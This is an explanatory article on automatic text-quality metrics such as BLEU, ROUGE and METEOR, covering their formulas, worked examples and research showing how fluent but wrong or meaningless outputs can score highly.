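# How automatic text metrics came to reward form without substance

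## How does an automatic metric score a text?

An automatic metric is a formula that gives a text a number meant to represent its quality. Researchers in language processing use metrics to judge machine translations, summaries and other machine-written text without paying people to read every output. Usually, a program compares the machine's text, called the candidate, with a reference written by a person, such as a professional translation of the same newspaper article. The more the candidate resembles the reference, the higher it scores. But a text can resemble a good one and still be wrong, and much of the research on metrics deals with that problem.

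The two best-known metrics are BLEU, which IBM researchers presented for translation in 2001, and ROUGE, which followed for summaries in 2004. Both are overlap metrics, which count the words and word sequences that the candidate and reference share. Neural metrics, such as BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, use a neural language model to compare the texts, and the model can treat two different words as similar in meaning. Model graders, also called LLM judges, are general language models that researchers prompt or train to score another system's output. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the most recent type of metric.

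### Why researchers wanted a cheap score

Before BLEU, evaluating a translation system usually meant hiring people to judge its output. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began a machine translation programme in 1991 and needed to compare three systems that used very different methods and translated different languages. In its first evaluation, in 1992, panels of professional translators judged the output. According to *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994), the organisers then stopped using the panels because few experts could commit a week or more to the work and the panels struggled to reach a consensus.

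Two simpler judgements took their place, and any literate English speaker could make them. Adequacy is how much of the intended meaning a text conveys. The evaluators went through a professional translation fragment by fragment and looked for the same information in the machine's version. Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text is, whatever it says. Here the evaluators read the machine's sentences without the professional translation beside them, and so without knowing whether the content was right. Both judgements used a scale from 1 to 5, as White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, records. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002), which instructed the raters in a later round of evaluations, attached these labels to the scales:

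| Score | Fluency of the candidate | Share of the reference's meaning in the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Flawless English | All |
| 4 | Good English | Most |
| 3 | Non-native English | Much |
| 2 | Disfluent English | Little |
| 1 | Incomprehensible | None |

A rater saw the candidate alone and scored its fluency, then saw the reference and scored adequacy. The instructions allowed an average of 30 seconds for both scores and discouraged pondering. At least two raters judged each translation. They didn't need to know Arabic or Chinese, since the reference served as a proxy for the original text. Human adequacy ratings thus compared one English text with another, as the automatic metrics later would.

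The ratings took a lot of labour. In ARPA's evaluation of January 1994, White and colleagues report, thirty evaluators made an average of 769 judgements each in one day. The 2002 plan covered 13,148 segments (roughly sentences) and budgeted 22 hours of rating for each judge, even though each would see only a fifth of the material. Rating was slower than the plan assumed, taking about a minute per segment for fluency and two minutes for adequacy, according to Cieri, Strassel and colleagues (2007) in *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics*.

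Reference translations also cost money. By the same account, 100,000 words cost about $25,000, or 25 cents a word, and take six to eight weeks. But once a reference is finished, a program can compare it with any number of candidates. Human ratings cover only the outputs that the raters read, so a developer who changes the system needs new ones. Doddington (2002) wrote in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* that evaluation had done little to guide translation research because it was too slow and too expensive for daily work.

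Researchers in summarisation had the same complaint. Their main shared test was the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran every year. According to *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), even a simple manual evaluation on DUC's scale would take more than 3,000 hours. The results were also hard to repeat, whereas a program gives the same text the same score every time. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (Lin and Hovy, 2002) reported low agreement between the people who judged the 2001 summaries. In 18% of that year's single-document data, the same judge had given the same pair of summaries more than one score. *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Lin and Hovy, 2003) cited that figure in arguing that the field had no convenient and repeatable evaluation method.

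### BLEU

IBM's researchers described their solution as an "evaluation understudy", a stand-in for the human judge. It works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The phrase "to the American plane" contains four 1-grams (single words), three 2-grams ("to the", "the American", "American plane"), two 3-grams and one 4-gram. Punctuation marks count as words, and capital letters make no difference.

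Precision and recall both measure how much the n-grams of two texts overlap. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, so it falls when the candidate contains material that the reference lacks. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate, so it falls when the candidate leaves something out.

BLEU uses precision rather than recall because it compares a candidate with several references at once, to allow for differences in word choice between good translators. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) explains that it is unclear what recall should mean in that setting, since no sensible candidate would contain all the words of four different translations. Precision avoids this problem because a word in the candidate counts as a match if any of the references contains it.

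BLEU clips n-gram counts to keep repetition from inflating precision. The clipped count of an n-gram is the number of times it occurs in the candidate or the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference, whichever is smaller. If a candidate consists of eighteen copies of "the" and each reference contains "the" once, clipping lowers the precision from 18/18 to 1/18.

For each length n, the program adds up the clipped counts over all the candidate sentences in the test set and divides by the number of n-grams in those sentences:

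pₙ = (sum of clipped n-gram matches) / (total n-grams in the candidates)

Precision alone would also favour very short candidates, because a system that translated only the two or three words it was sure of would make few mistakes. BLEU makes up for the missing recall with a brevity penalty, BP. Let c be the total length of the candidates and r the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length to the candidate. Then:

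BP = 1 if c > r

BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

When the two lengths are equal, the exponent is 0 and the penalty is 1, which leaves the score unchanged. A candidate of 12 words against a reference of 18 has a penalty of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, which lowers its score by nearly 40%.

The full formula combines the precisions for the various lengths and multiplies the result by the penalty:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N)

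In the standard version, N is 4 and each weight w is 1/4, so the score is the geometric mean of the four precisions (the fourth root of p₁p₂p₃p₄) multiplied by the penalty. The score is zero if any of the precisions is zero. A single sentence can easily contain no matching 4-gram, which is one reason BLEU's designers intended it for a whole test set and pooled the counts before dividing.

The score runs from 0 to 1. Papineni (2002), who led the work at IBM, connected single-word matches to adequacy and longer n-gram matches to fluency, the two human scales. The idea is that the right words carry the content, while longer runs in the right order are a sign of grammatical English. Papineni also described the method as "cheap, fast, and good".

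### A worked example

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) includes an example from NIST's 2005 translation evaluation that shows how the arithmetic works. The example comes from a news item about a man named Orejuela, who is boarding a plane to Miami. The machine translation, or candidate, is "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ...", which breaks down after the comma. Four human translations serve as references. One begins "Orejuela appeared calm as he was led to the American plane", and another has him "being escorted to the plane".

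The candidate has 18 tokens, counting two commas and a full stop. Fifteen of them earn credit. "When" and "taken" occur in none of the references. The second comma loses its credit to clipping, because no reference contains more than one comma. "To" occurs twice in the candidate and keeps both matches, since at least one reference uses it that often. The longer n-grams follow the same rule:

| n | n-grams in the candidate | Matches | Precision | Which ones match |
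|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.833 | all but "when", "taken" and one comma |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.588 | among them "appeared calm", "he was", "which will" |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.313 | among them "to the American", "the American plane" |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.200 | "to the American plane" and two runs from "to Miami, Florida." |

The reference closest in length also has 18 tokens, so c equals r and the brevity penalty is 1. If this one sentence were the whole test set, its score would be:

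BLEU = 1 × (15/18 × 10/17 × 5/16 × 3/15)^(1/4) = 0.0306^(1/4) ≈ 0.42

The precisions normally drop quickly as n grows, because one wrong word in the middle of a sentence prevents a match for only one 1-gram but for up to four 4-grams. "Taken", for instance, prevents a match for every longer n-gram that contains it, such as "was taken to the".

### ROUGE and METEOR

BLEU's success led Lin and Hovy to run IBM's program, unmodified, on the summaries from DUC 2001. Its ranking of the systems agreed moderately well with the human ranking. On summaries of single documents, the rank correlation, for which 1 means an identical order, was 0.66 with one reference and 0.82 with three. But BLEU measures how much of the machine's text matches the reference, while DUC's human assessors measured a form of recall, marking how much of a human summary the machine's summary covered. Lin and Hovy therefore divided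 the number of matches by the total in the reference instead. They found that counting single words, leaving out common function words such as "the", matched the human ranking better than BLEU's mixture of word sequences of different lengths.

Lin built this idea into ROUGE, whose name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. ROUGE is a family of measures. The simplest is ROUGE-N:

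ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate) / (total n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. When there are several references, the program scores the candidate against each and keeps the best result. In practice, it also averages over subsets of the references. With four, for example, it leaves out each in turn, takes the candidate's best score against the other three, and averages the four results. It can also score each omitted reference against the other three to estimate how well a human summary would do under the same conditions.

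ROUGE-L replaces n-grams of fixed length with the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference sentence X has m words and the candidate sentence Y has n words, then:

R = LCS(X, Y) / m

P = LCS(X, Y) / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

R is recall, P is precision, and β sets the balance between them. With β = 1, the two count equally. For the DUC evaluations, Lin set β so high that only recall mattered.

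In Lin's example, the subsequence distinguishes two candidates that have the same ROUGE-2 score. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one of the reference's three word pairs, "the gunman", so both have a ROUGE-2 score of 1/3. But the first has three of the reference's words in the right order ("police", "the", "gunman") and the second has only two, so with β = 1 their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5.

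For a summary of several sentences, the program compares each reference sentence with all the candidate's sentences and pools the words that match. Suppose a reference sentence has five words. One candidate sentence shares the first and second, and another shares the first, third and fifth. Together they cover four of the five words, so the reference sentence contributes 4/5. The package also includes ROUGE-W, which gives extra credit when matching words are next to each other, and ROUGE-S, which counts matching pairs of words that appear in the same order, with any gap between them.

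METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie designed for translation, pairs individual words in the candidate with words in a reference. Two words can match if they are identical, share a stem ("computer" and "computers"), or are synonyms. The score combines precision and recall, with most of the weight on recall, and falls by up to half when the matching words are scattered or out of order.

### The case for trusting the scores

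All of these formulas assume that resemblance to a good text indicates quality. Lin and Hovy openly adopted this assumption from BLEU, holding that the closer a summary is to a professional's, the better it is. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR do not take the original document as input, so they can register a candidate's meaning only through the words it shares with the reference. To test whether that is enough, the designers scored a set of systems with the metric, collected human scores for the same systems, and calculated the correlation between the two.

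Callison-Burch and colleagues report that in the paper introducing BLEU, Papineni and three co-authors at IBM showed that the score agreed with human judgements in ranking five Chinese-to-English systems and could tell human translations from machine translations. DARPA then commissioned NIST to build an evaluation tool on IBM's design. In a report on that work, Doddington checked BLEU against the adequacy and fluency ratings from 1994 and 2001 evaluations of translation into English from French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. For machine translations, the correlation was above 90% in every comparison except the fluency of the Japanese systems. Doddington pointed out that those systems were very similar in quality, which leaves less real difference for any score to detect. BLEU was also about as stable as the human ratings when the choice of documents changed. NIST's tool became the main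 evaluation measure for translation in TIDES, DARPA's language research programme.

These are correlations between averages. Each system contributes one point, its mean score over many documents, and the Chinese data included only six commercial systems. The figures are good evidence that BLEU could put such systems in roughly the right order, which was what DARPA needed, but they do not establish how far to trust the score of a single sentence. On the Chinese-to-English data from 2003, with seven systems, Banerjee and Lavie measured a system-level correlation of 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for METEOR. Recall of single words alone, a very crude measure of resemblance, reached 0.941.

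Lin tested seventeen variants of ROUGE on three years of DUC data. The table gives the correlation with human scores for three of the variants, using one reference and the unaltered text.

| Task | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, 100 words (2001) | 12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One document, 100 words (2002) | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One document, 10 words (2003) | 14 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
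| Several documents, 100 words (2003) | 18 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The agreement was high for summaries of single documents, and almost perfect in 2002. Lin suggested that the larger sample that year, 295 summaries per system instead of 149, might account for the improvement. High agreement was harder to reach for summaries of several documents. Using more references and leaving out function words usually helped, but Lin called achieving high correlation on this task an open research problem.

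The human scores in these comparisons measured coverage. An assessor went through one human summary unit by unit and recorded how much of each unit the machine's summary expressed. DUC's assessors also rated grammar and coherence, but Lin did not use those ratings. ROUGE makes nearly the same comparison as the coverage assessors, but it measures shared words instead of shared content. The correlations support it as a substitute specifically for human judgements of coverage.

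## Why can a wrong translation get a high BLEU score?

BLEU counts the runs of up to four words that a translation shares with a reference translation. The score doesn't depend on how those runs fit together or on what the unmatched words mean. A translation can therefore keep most of its matches and still be nonsense, or fluently state the opposite of the source.

### How many sentences share a score?

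Callison-Burch and colleagues worked out how many ways there are to rearrange a candidate without lowering its score. Take a candidate of k words in which b of the neighbouring pairs match a reference. There are k − 1 neighbouring pairs in all, so k − 1 − b of them don't match. Cutting the candidate at each unmatched pair produces k − b pieces. A run of three or four words can match only if every pair inside it matches, so each matching run lies within a single piece. Shuffling the pieces therefore breaks no match and leaves the length unchanged. The number of possible orders is:

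(k − b)! = (k − b) × (k − b − 1) × … × 2 × 1

The sentence about Orejuela's flight to Miami has 18 words and 10 matching pairs, which leaves eight pieces. Two of them are long: "to the American plane" and "to Miami, Florida." with its full stop. Three are pairs: "appeared calm", "he was" and "which will". The rest are "when", "taken" and a comma. Eight pieces have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and this is one of them:

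> to Miami, Florida. he was when to the American plane taken which will, appeared calm

The reordered translation has as many matches of each length as the original, so it gets the same score of about 0.42. Some orders score higher because two pieces can form a new match where they meet. For example, putting "he was" directly before "to Miami" creates the pair "was to", which appears in one of the references.

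The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of pieces. Callison-Burch and colleagues also examined the output of the system with the second-highest BLEU score in NIST's 2005 evaluation, and some of its sentences had more than 10⁷³ possible orders. A sentence needs at least 55 pieces for the factorial to be that large, so these were long sentences with many unmatched pairs.

Other changes also leave the score intact. Since "when" and "taken" don't match any reference, they can be replaced with other unmatched words without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest "black" and "helicopters". A candidate can also combine fragments of different references. One of their examples starts "was being led to the calm as he was" and has as many matches of each length as the real translation. It contains both "carry" and "take", which different translators had chosen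 for the same word in the source. Each additional reference provides more such fragments.

Finally, BLEU gives every match the same weight, so leaving out "Miami" lowers the score no more than leaving out a "the" that is part of the same number of matches.

### One missing word

Any reader would reject the scrambled sentences. A fluent sentence with one crucial mistake is more dangerous, and it can score much higher. Suppose that the reference is:

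> Doctors at the hospital said on Friday that this medicine is not safe for children under five years old.

The sentence has 20 words, counting the full stop, and none of them occurs twice. Now suppose that the candidate is identical except that "not" is missing. All 19 of its words match. Of its 18 pairs, only "is safe" is absent from the reference. Two of the 17 3-grams and three of the 16 4-grams also fail to match, because they run across the gap. The candidate is one word too short, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 20/19), or about 0.95:

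BLEU = 0.95 × (19/19 × 17/18 × 15/17 × 13/16)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

For comparison, here is a correct paraphrase, also 20 words long:

> Hospital doctors said on Friday that it would be dangerous to give this medicine to children younger than five.

This candidate shares only one 4-gram with the reference, "said on Friday that", and scores 0.17. The table adds two more candidates, each of which differs from the reference by one word.

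| Candidate | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" deleted | 19/19 | 17/18 | 15/17 | 13/16 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| "Nobody" for "Doctors" | 19/20 | 18/19 | 17/18 | 16/17 | 1 | 0.95 |
| "stated" for "said" | 19/20 | 17/19 | 15/18 | 13/17 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Correct paraphrase | 11/20 | 4/19 | 2/18 | 1/17 | 1 | 0.17 |

The harmless synonym "stated" lowers the score about as much as the missing "not". The word "Nobody" in "Nobody at the hospital said" negates the whole report, but it lowers the score much less than either because the first word of a sentence belongs to only one n-gram of each length.

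More references could raise the paraphrase's score, since one of them might use "dangerous" or "younger than five". But they couldn't lower the score of the sentence without "not", because it would keep all its matches with the first reference.

Giving content words more weight would not solve the problem either, because "not" is a function word. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, show this with an Arabic tweet. The reference translation is "People are dead, starving in your presence, may God not forgive you", and Twitter's translation service left out the "not". Later versions of METEOR give function words less weight than content words, and METEOR scored the mistranslation at 0.91. BLEU's formula gives it 0.81, but gives only 0.78 to a correct translation with "hungry" in place of "starving".

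Saadany and Orăsan also edited 100 restaurant reviews by hand. In one version of each review they changed a word without affecting the opinion, and in another they changed a word to reverse it. On BLEU and the study's two other metrics, the average scores of the two versions differed by at most 3 points out of 100. In a review that called a restaurant's pizza "the best", replacing "best" with "worst" gave a BLEU score of 0.73, while replacing "crusted" with "layer" gave 0.76. "Best" is nearer the middle of the sentence, so it belongs to more 4-grams, which is enough to explain the gap.

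### Errors in real translations

There are other cases like the Twitter example. *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) studied how systems handled negation in the 2018 and 2019 evaluations at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. One Turkish sentence advises people not to run for public office if they can't take heat from voters. The best Turkish-to-English system lost this advice but still produced fluent English: "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty".

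Callison-Burch and colleagues give an example in which a bad translation and a good one have nearly the same number of matches. A news item in NIST's 2005 evaluation reported that Kharazi, Iran's foreign minister, would boycott a conference because King Abdullah II of Jordan had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One system wrote of "Kharazi's statements to the conference", left out the boycott, and garbled who had accused whom. Another wrote that he "will not attend the conference" and got the rest right. The table includes two judges' ratings of each translation, out of 5.

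| Candidate | 1-gram matches | 2-gram matches | 3-gram matches | 4-gram matches | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boycott left out | 27 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Boycott conveyed | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |

Both candidates are about 30 words long. Before any brevity penalty, these counts give scores of roughly 0.59 for the bad translation and 0.57 for the good one. "Will not attend" means the same as the reference's "would boycott", but the formula does not count them as a match.

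In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) measured how often BLEU misses such errors. They took 1,000 machine translations into English, introduced one mistake at a time, and checked whether the score fell. BLEU scored the undamaged translation higher in 80% of cases with critical errors, such as reversed negation, wrong numbers and missing subjects, and in 72% of cases with minor errors, such as misspellings and missing punctuation.

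Ties counted as failures, and they are easy to produce because replacing one unmatched word with another leaves the score unchanged. The percentages also leave out the size of the drop, so an error that lowered the score by a hundredth of a point counted as a success. But when Karpinska and colleagues shuffled all the words of a translation, BLEU fell every time. A random shuffle breaks matching word pairs, whereas the rearrangements that Callison-Burch and colleagues counted preserve them all.

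BLEU has the same weakness with translations by a large language model. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini translate classical texts, edited the results, and used translations by the nineteenth-century scholar James Legge as references. They concluded that BLEU failed to penalise dropped subjects and wrongly translated words. They standardised their figures within each metric, so each figure shows how a drop compares with that metric's average for all edits. Removing the space from a Chinese name, which does no harm, lowered BLEU by more than the average edit, while replacing a word with a wrong one lowered it by less.

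### What do the highest-scoring translations look like?

Hand-made errors show that bad translations can get high BLEU scores. In *Climbing Mount BLEU*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016) investigated what a translation system would produce if it searched only for high scores.

They started with Moses, a statistical system that builds translations from a table of phrases and their possible equivalents. They trained it on about 1.5 million German-English sentence pairs and had it translate 52 news documents. A second program, Docent, then made random changes to each translation, such as choosing a different equivalent for a phrase or swapping two phrases. Docent compared the result with the reference and kept a change only if it raised the document's BLEU score. The search ran for about 34 million steps.

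The average score rose from 19.3 to 50.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers then compared the two versions of the first 100 sentences without knowing which was which. They judged the original Moses translation better in 59 cases and the high-BLEU version better in 23, with 18 ties. The sentences that got worse often got much worse, while the improvements were usually slight.

One reference reads "in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system". The search turned Moses's clumsy but partly understandable translation into this:

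> the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american

Nearly every word is part of a matching sequence, but the sentence breaks off before it reaches what the measures undermine. In another case, the program reproduced an entire reference about a medical risk factor, then added "cancers" after the full stop.

Starting from random phrases instead of Moses's output gave a similar result, with the average score rising from 3.6 to 50.2. Smith and colleagues also tested whether the search was at fault by replacing the human reference with a text that Docent had built from its own phrase table. The average score reached 98.4, so the search could evidently find a target when the table contained the necessary phrases. The table often lacked the phrases needed to match a human reference, and the program then collected the longest fragments it could and left the remaining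 words between them.

The experiment began as an attempt to find good translations for adjusting a system's settings. In their first report on it, *BLEU Is Not the Colour*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2014) explain that the search ended up near the reference only in the sense that BLEU measures, not in the linguistically meaningful sense one might expect.

### What can BLEU's defenders reply?

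Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote in *BLEU* (2002) that the score has to agree with human judgement only when averaged over a test set. Their example is a system that writes "East Asian economy" when all the references have "economy of East Asia". The system loses several longer matches even though its wording is also valid. Other systems will lose matches the same way elsewhere, so the effect should cancel out when systems are compared.

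This is a good defence against accidents of wording, but a much weaker one against a mistake that one system makes more often than another, because a consistent difference doesn't cancel out. The effect on the score can also be too small to notice. Hossain and colleagues found negation in between 9.6% and 20% of the sentences in the WMT test sets, depending on the languages. The share of these sentences that systems got wrong ranged from under 3% for translations from Finnish to 17% for translations from Turkish. If a fifth of the sentences contain negation and 17% of those are wrong, about 3.4% of the test set is affected. If each error took 0.14 off the score for its sentence, as in the sentence about the medicine, the overall score would fall by about 0.005, or half a point out of 100. Slightly better word choices elsewhere could easily offset that.

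Callison-Burch and colleagues accept part of this defence. They consider BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems of similar design. They advise against using it to look for improvements that occur only rarely in a test set. They also advise against using it to compare very different kinds of systems, because they found that BLEU scores conflicted with human ratings in such comparisons.

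Real systems also don't shuffle their phrases at random. Callison-Burch and colleagues call their count a theoretical point, and the number of possible bad sentences doesn't show that any system produces them. The experiment by Smith and colleagues partly supports this objection. As BLEU rose, the scores that Moses uses to choose between translations fell, including the one for how natural the English is, so a system working normally would have avoided most of these sentences. Smith and colleagues also point out that their search had access to the references, and that BLEU is often a good measure of translations produced without regard to BLEU. Their results are a warning mainly for people who train systems to raise the score.

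The reply deals with word salad, though, and a sentence that has lost its "not" still reads naturally. How much that matters now depends on how often systems still drop the negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six open language models on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and found that they kept negation almost perfectly. Many of the test sentences were short, single clauses with an explicit "not" or its equivalent, which are easier than the Turkish example. But dropped negation is probably much rarer than it was in 2018. A wrong number or name would lower BLEU just as little, since the arithmetic is the same for any word in the same position.

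Finally, Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible rearrangements shrinks as a translation approaches a reference. A candidate identical to the reference is a single piece and has only one order. The sentence about the medicine without its "not" has 19 words and 17 matching pairs, so it has two pieces and only two possible orders. This leaves almost no scrambled versions, but the sentence is wrong even in its original order.

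A translation can also improve without getting closer to the reference. The correct paraphrase about the medicine has 20 words and 4 matching pairs, so its words can be arranged in 16!, or about 21 trillion, orders that keep those pairs together. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found the same gap between wording and meaning on a larger scale. They asked linguists to reword German reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. Raters who checked the reworded versions against the English source gave them an average of 81.8 out of 100 for adequacy, slightly below the 85.3 for the originals. Yet machine translations shared far fewer n-grams with the reworded references than with the originals, so their BLEU scores were much lower.

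Human translations don't come close to a full match either. In tests by Papineni and colleagues, a human translation of about 500 sentences scored 0.26 against two professional references and 0.35 against four.

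## Why can a bad summary get a high ROUGE score?

Lin designed ROUGE around recall, so a meaningless word doesn't directly lower a summary's score. It only takes up room that a matching word could have used. A program that picks words a human summary is likely to contain can therefore score well without producing a proper sentence.

### A summary made of word pairs

*Older Versions of the ROUGEeval Summarization Evaluation System Were Easier to Fool* (Sjöbergh, 2007) describes a program that counted how often each word followed another in the source article, then strung the most frequent pairs together. A pair such as "in the" could lead to any frequent pair that began with "the". The program did not ensure that the result was grammatical or true. Its summaries still earned high ROUGE scores, although human readers would not consider them good.

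The trick works because of the length limit. When a summary can contain only so many words, the way to maximise recall is to choose the words most likely to be in the reference. Many of these are function words such as "the" and "of", which occur in almost any English text. The others are names and topic words that the article repeats, and human summarisers tend to repeat them too. But people choose their own wording, and lose matches whenever the reference's writer chose differently. *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* concludes that even humans can't produce optimal summaries by this measure. On three standard datasets, simple programs that always took the best next step appeared to reach the optimum.

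### Which settings catch the trick?

ROUGE has several variants, and some are harder to fool. Suppose that the reference is:

> The government of Peru said on Monday that the price of bread will rise in the capital.

Here is a correct summary of the same imaginary article:

> Peru announced on Monday that bread will soon cost more in Lima, its capital, because of drought.

And here is a chain of plausible word pairs:

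> will in the capital of the price of the government on the capital in the government that

All three texts have 17 words, leaving out punctuation.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-1 without function words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct summary | 9/17 = 0.53 | 3/16 = 0.19 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 8/17 = 0.47 |
| Chain of pairs | 12/17 = 0.71 | 5/16 = 0.31 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 7/17 = 0.41 |

The chain gets the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores. Precision would not change that, because it divides the same matches by the candidate's length, and the candidates are as long as the reference. Precision helps only against candidates longer than the reference.

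If function words are left out, the correct summary scores higher than the chain, because nine of the chain's twelve matches are words like "the" and "in". The correct summary also scores higher under ROUGE-L, which ignores matches that are out of order, because the chain loses five matches and the correct summary loses one. But a different chain could repeat more topic words or follow the article's order more closely. Sjöbergh found that the method could be adapted to get bad summaries high scores under different ROUGE settings.

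Matching word pairs is a weak test of word order, even in short sentences. In slides for the workshop where ROUGE was introduced, Lin (2004) included another candidate for the reference "police killed the gunman". "The gunman police killed" contains two of the reference's three word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 score is twice that of "police kill the gunman", which is wrong only in its tense. ROUGE-L scores "police kill the gunman" higher. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so even "the gunman killed police" would get a full score.

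### Did ordinary systems benefit?

Sjöbergh set out to fool the metric, but ordinary systems could also get scores far too high for the quality of their summaries. In 2007 and 2008, an annual evaluation asked for update summaries, which tell readers what is new since an earlier set of articles. Conroy, Schlesinger and O'Leary (2011) report in *Nouveau-ROUGE* that ROUGE could not distinguish several systems' summaries from human ones. But when people judged the summaries' content and overall usefulness, no system came close to human level.

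Repetition is one fault that recall tends to miss. In a comment on hal's *More complaining about automatic evaluation* (2008), a DUC 2007 participant described a system tuned to raise ROUGE that ranked in the top ten on three ROUGE measures but 27th out of 30 for avoiding redundancy.

Good ROUGE scores could also lead people to doubt their own reading of a summary. Reiter (2022), in *Why is ROUGE so popular*, describes a master's student who had tested several popular summarisation models. Reiter pointed out that every summary the student had shown was deeply flawed, and that many contained invented information. The student found this hard to accept because the ROUGE scores were good and every summarisation paper the student had read used ROUGE.

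### Answers that don't answer the question

Researchers also use ROUGE for tasks other than summarisation. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) examined its use on ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question had about twelve human answers on average, and a system's ROUGE-L score was the highest its answer received against any of them.

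Krishna and colleagues first built a system that took first place on the public leaderboard. They then scored two methods that made no attempt to answer the question. One copied the question five times, and the other returned a random answer from the training data, usually about an unrelated topic. The table also includes RAG and BART + DPR, two existing systems that retrieve documents before writing an answer. The last row gives the score of the longest human answer against the other human answers to the same question.

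| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation set | ROUGE-L, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |

Copying the question beat both existing systems on the validation set and one of them on the test set. A copied question contains names and topic words that a real answer is likely to repeat. A random answer has few of those, but it shares the style and many of the common words of a real ELI5 answer. In one case, a random answer about internet "fast lanes" scored 19.4 for a question about shielding electronics, while a human answer that explained how to seal a metal container scored 18.6.

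The leaderboard system scored higher than the human answers, so Krishna and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between the two. The volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the system's in 14%, and called the rest a tie. In interviews, they said both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually drifted off topic.

Length probably explains part of the system's advantage. Its answers averaged 187 words, while example answers from a public demonstration of a BART model averaged 59. When Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers short, its ROUGE-L score fell. One of its longer answers, on why boats are white, suggested that being easier to spot is useful "if you're a pirate" and then repeated the same few reasons.

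The human row probably understates how well people could score on this metric. Reddit users can see earlier answers and may deliberately write something different, which reduces the overlap between answers. The volunteers weren't ideal judges either, since most were computer science students and the questions ranged over history, politics and biology. But they didn't need expertise to see that a question repeated five times isn't an answer. The leaderboard's combined score still used ROUGE-L, counting it only when the first document a system retrieved was a correct one.

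ELI5 is an especially hard case for overlap metrics because a question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers that share few words. Two summaries of one article at least draw on the same text. The result is therefore strong evidence against using ROUGE for open-ended answers, but weaker evidence against using it for summaries.

### One summary, many scores

A ROUGE score also depends on the program that calculates it. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores and found that only 20% gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation, and only 5% listed the settings.

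To see how much the settings matter, Grusky used ROUGE to score the same set of summaries in different ways. The summaries came from Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of a news article. The articles were from CNN / Daily Mail, a standard dataset that uses the news sites' own bullet-point highlights as references. The baseline was the original ROUGE program, reporting F1, which weights precision and recall equally.

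| Change to the calculation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove function words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Ignore sentence boundaries | no effect | no effect | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |

The average difference between the five leading models on this dataset was 0.50 points for ROUGE-1. Reducing words to stems, so that "rises" matches "rise", added three times as much to the score. Grusky suspects that about half of published scores use stemming. Reporting recall gives a large gain because Lead-3's summaries are long compared with the highlights, and recall doesn't penalise the extra text.

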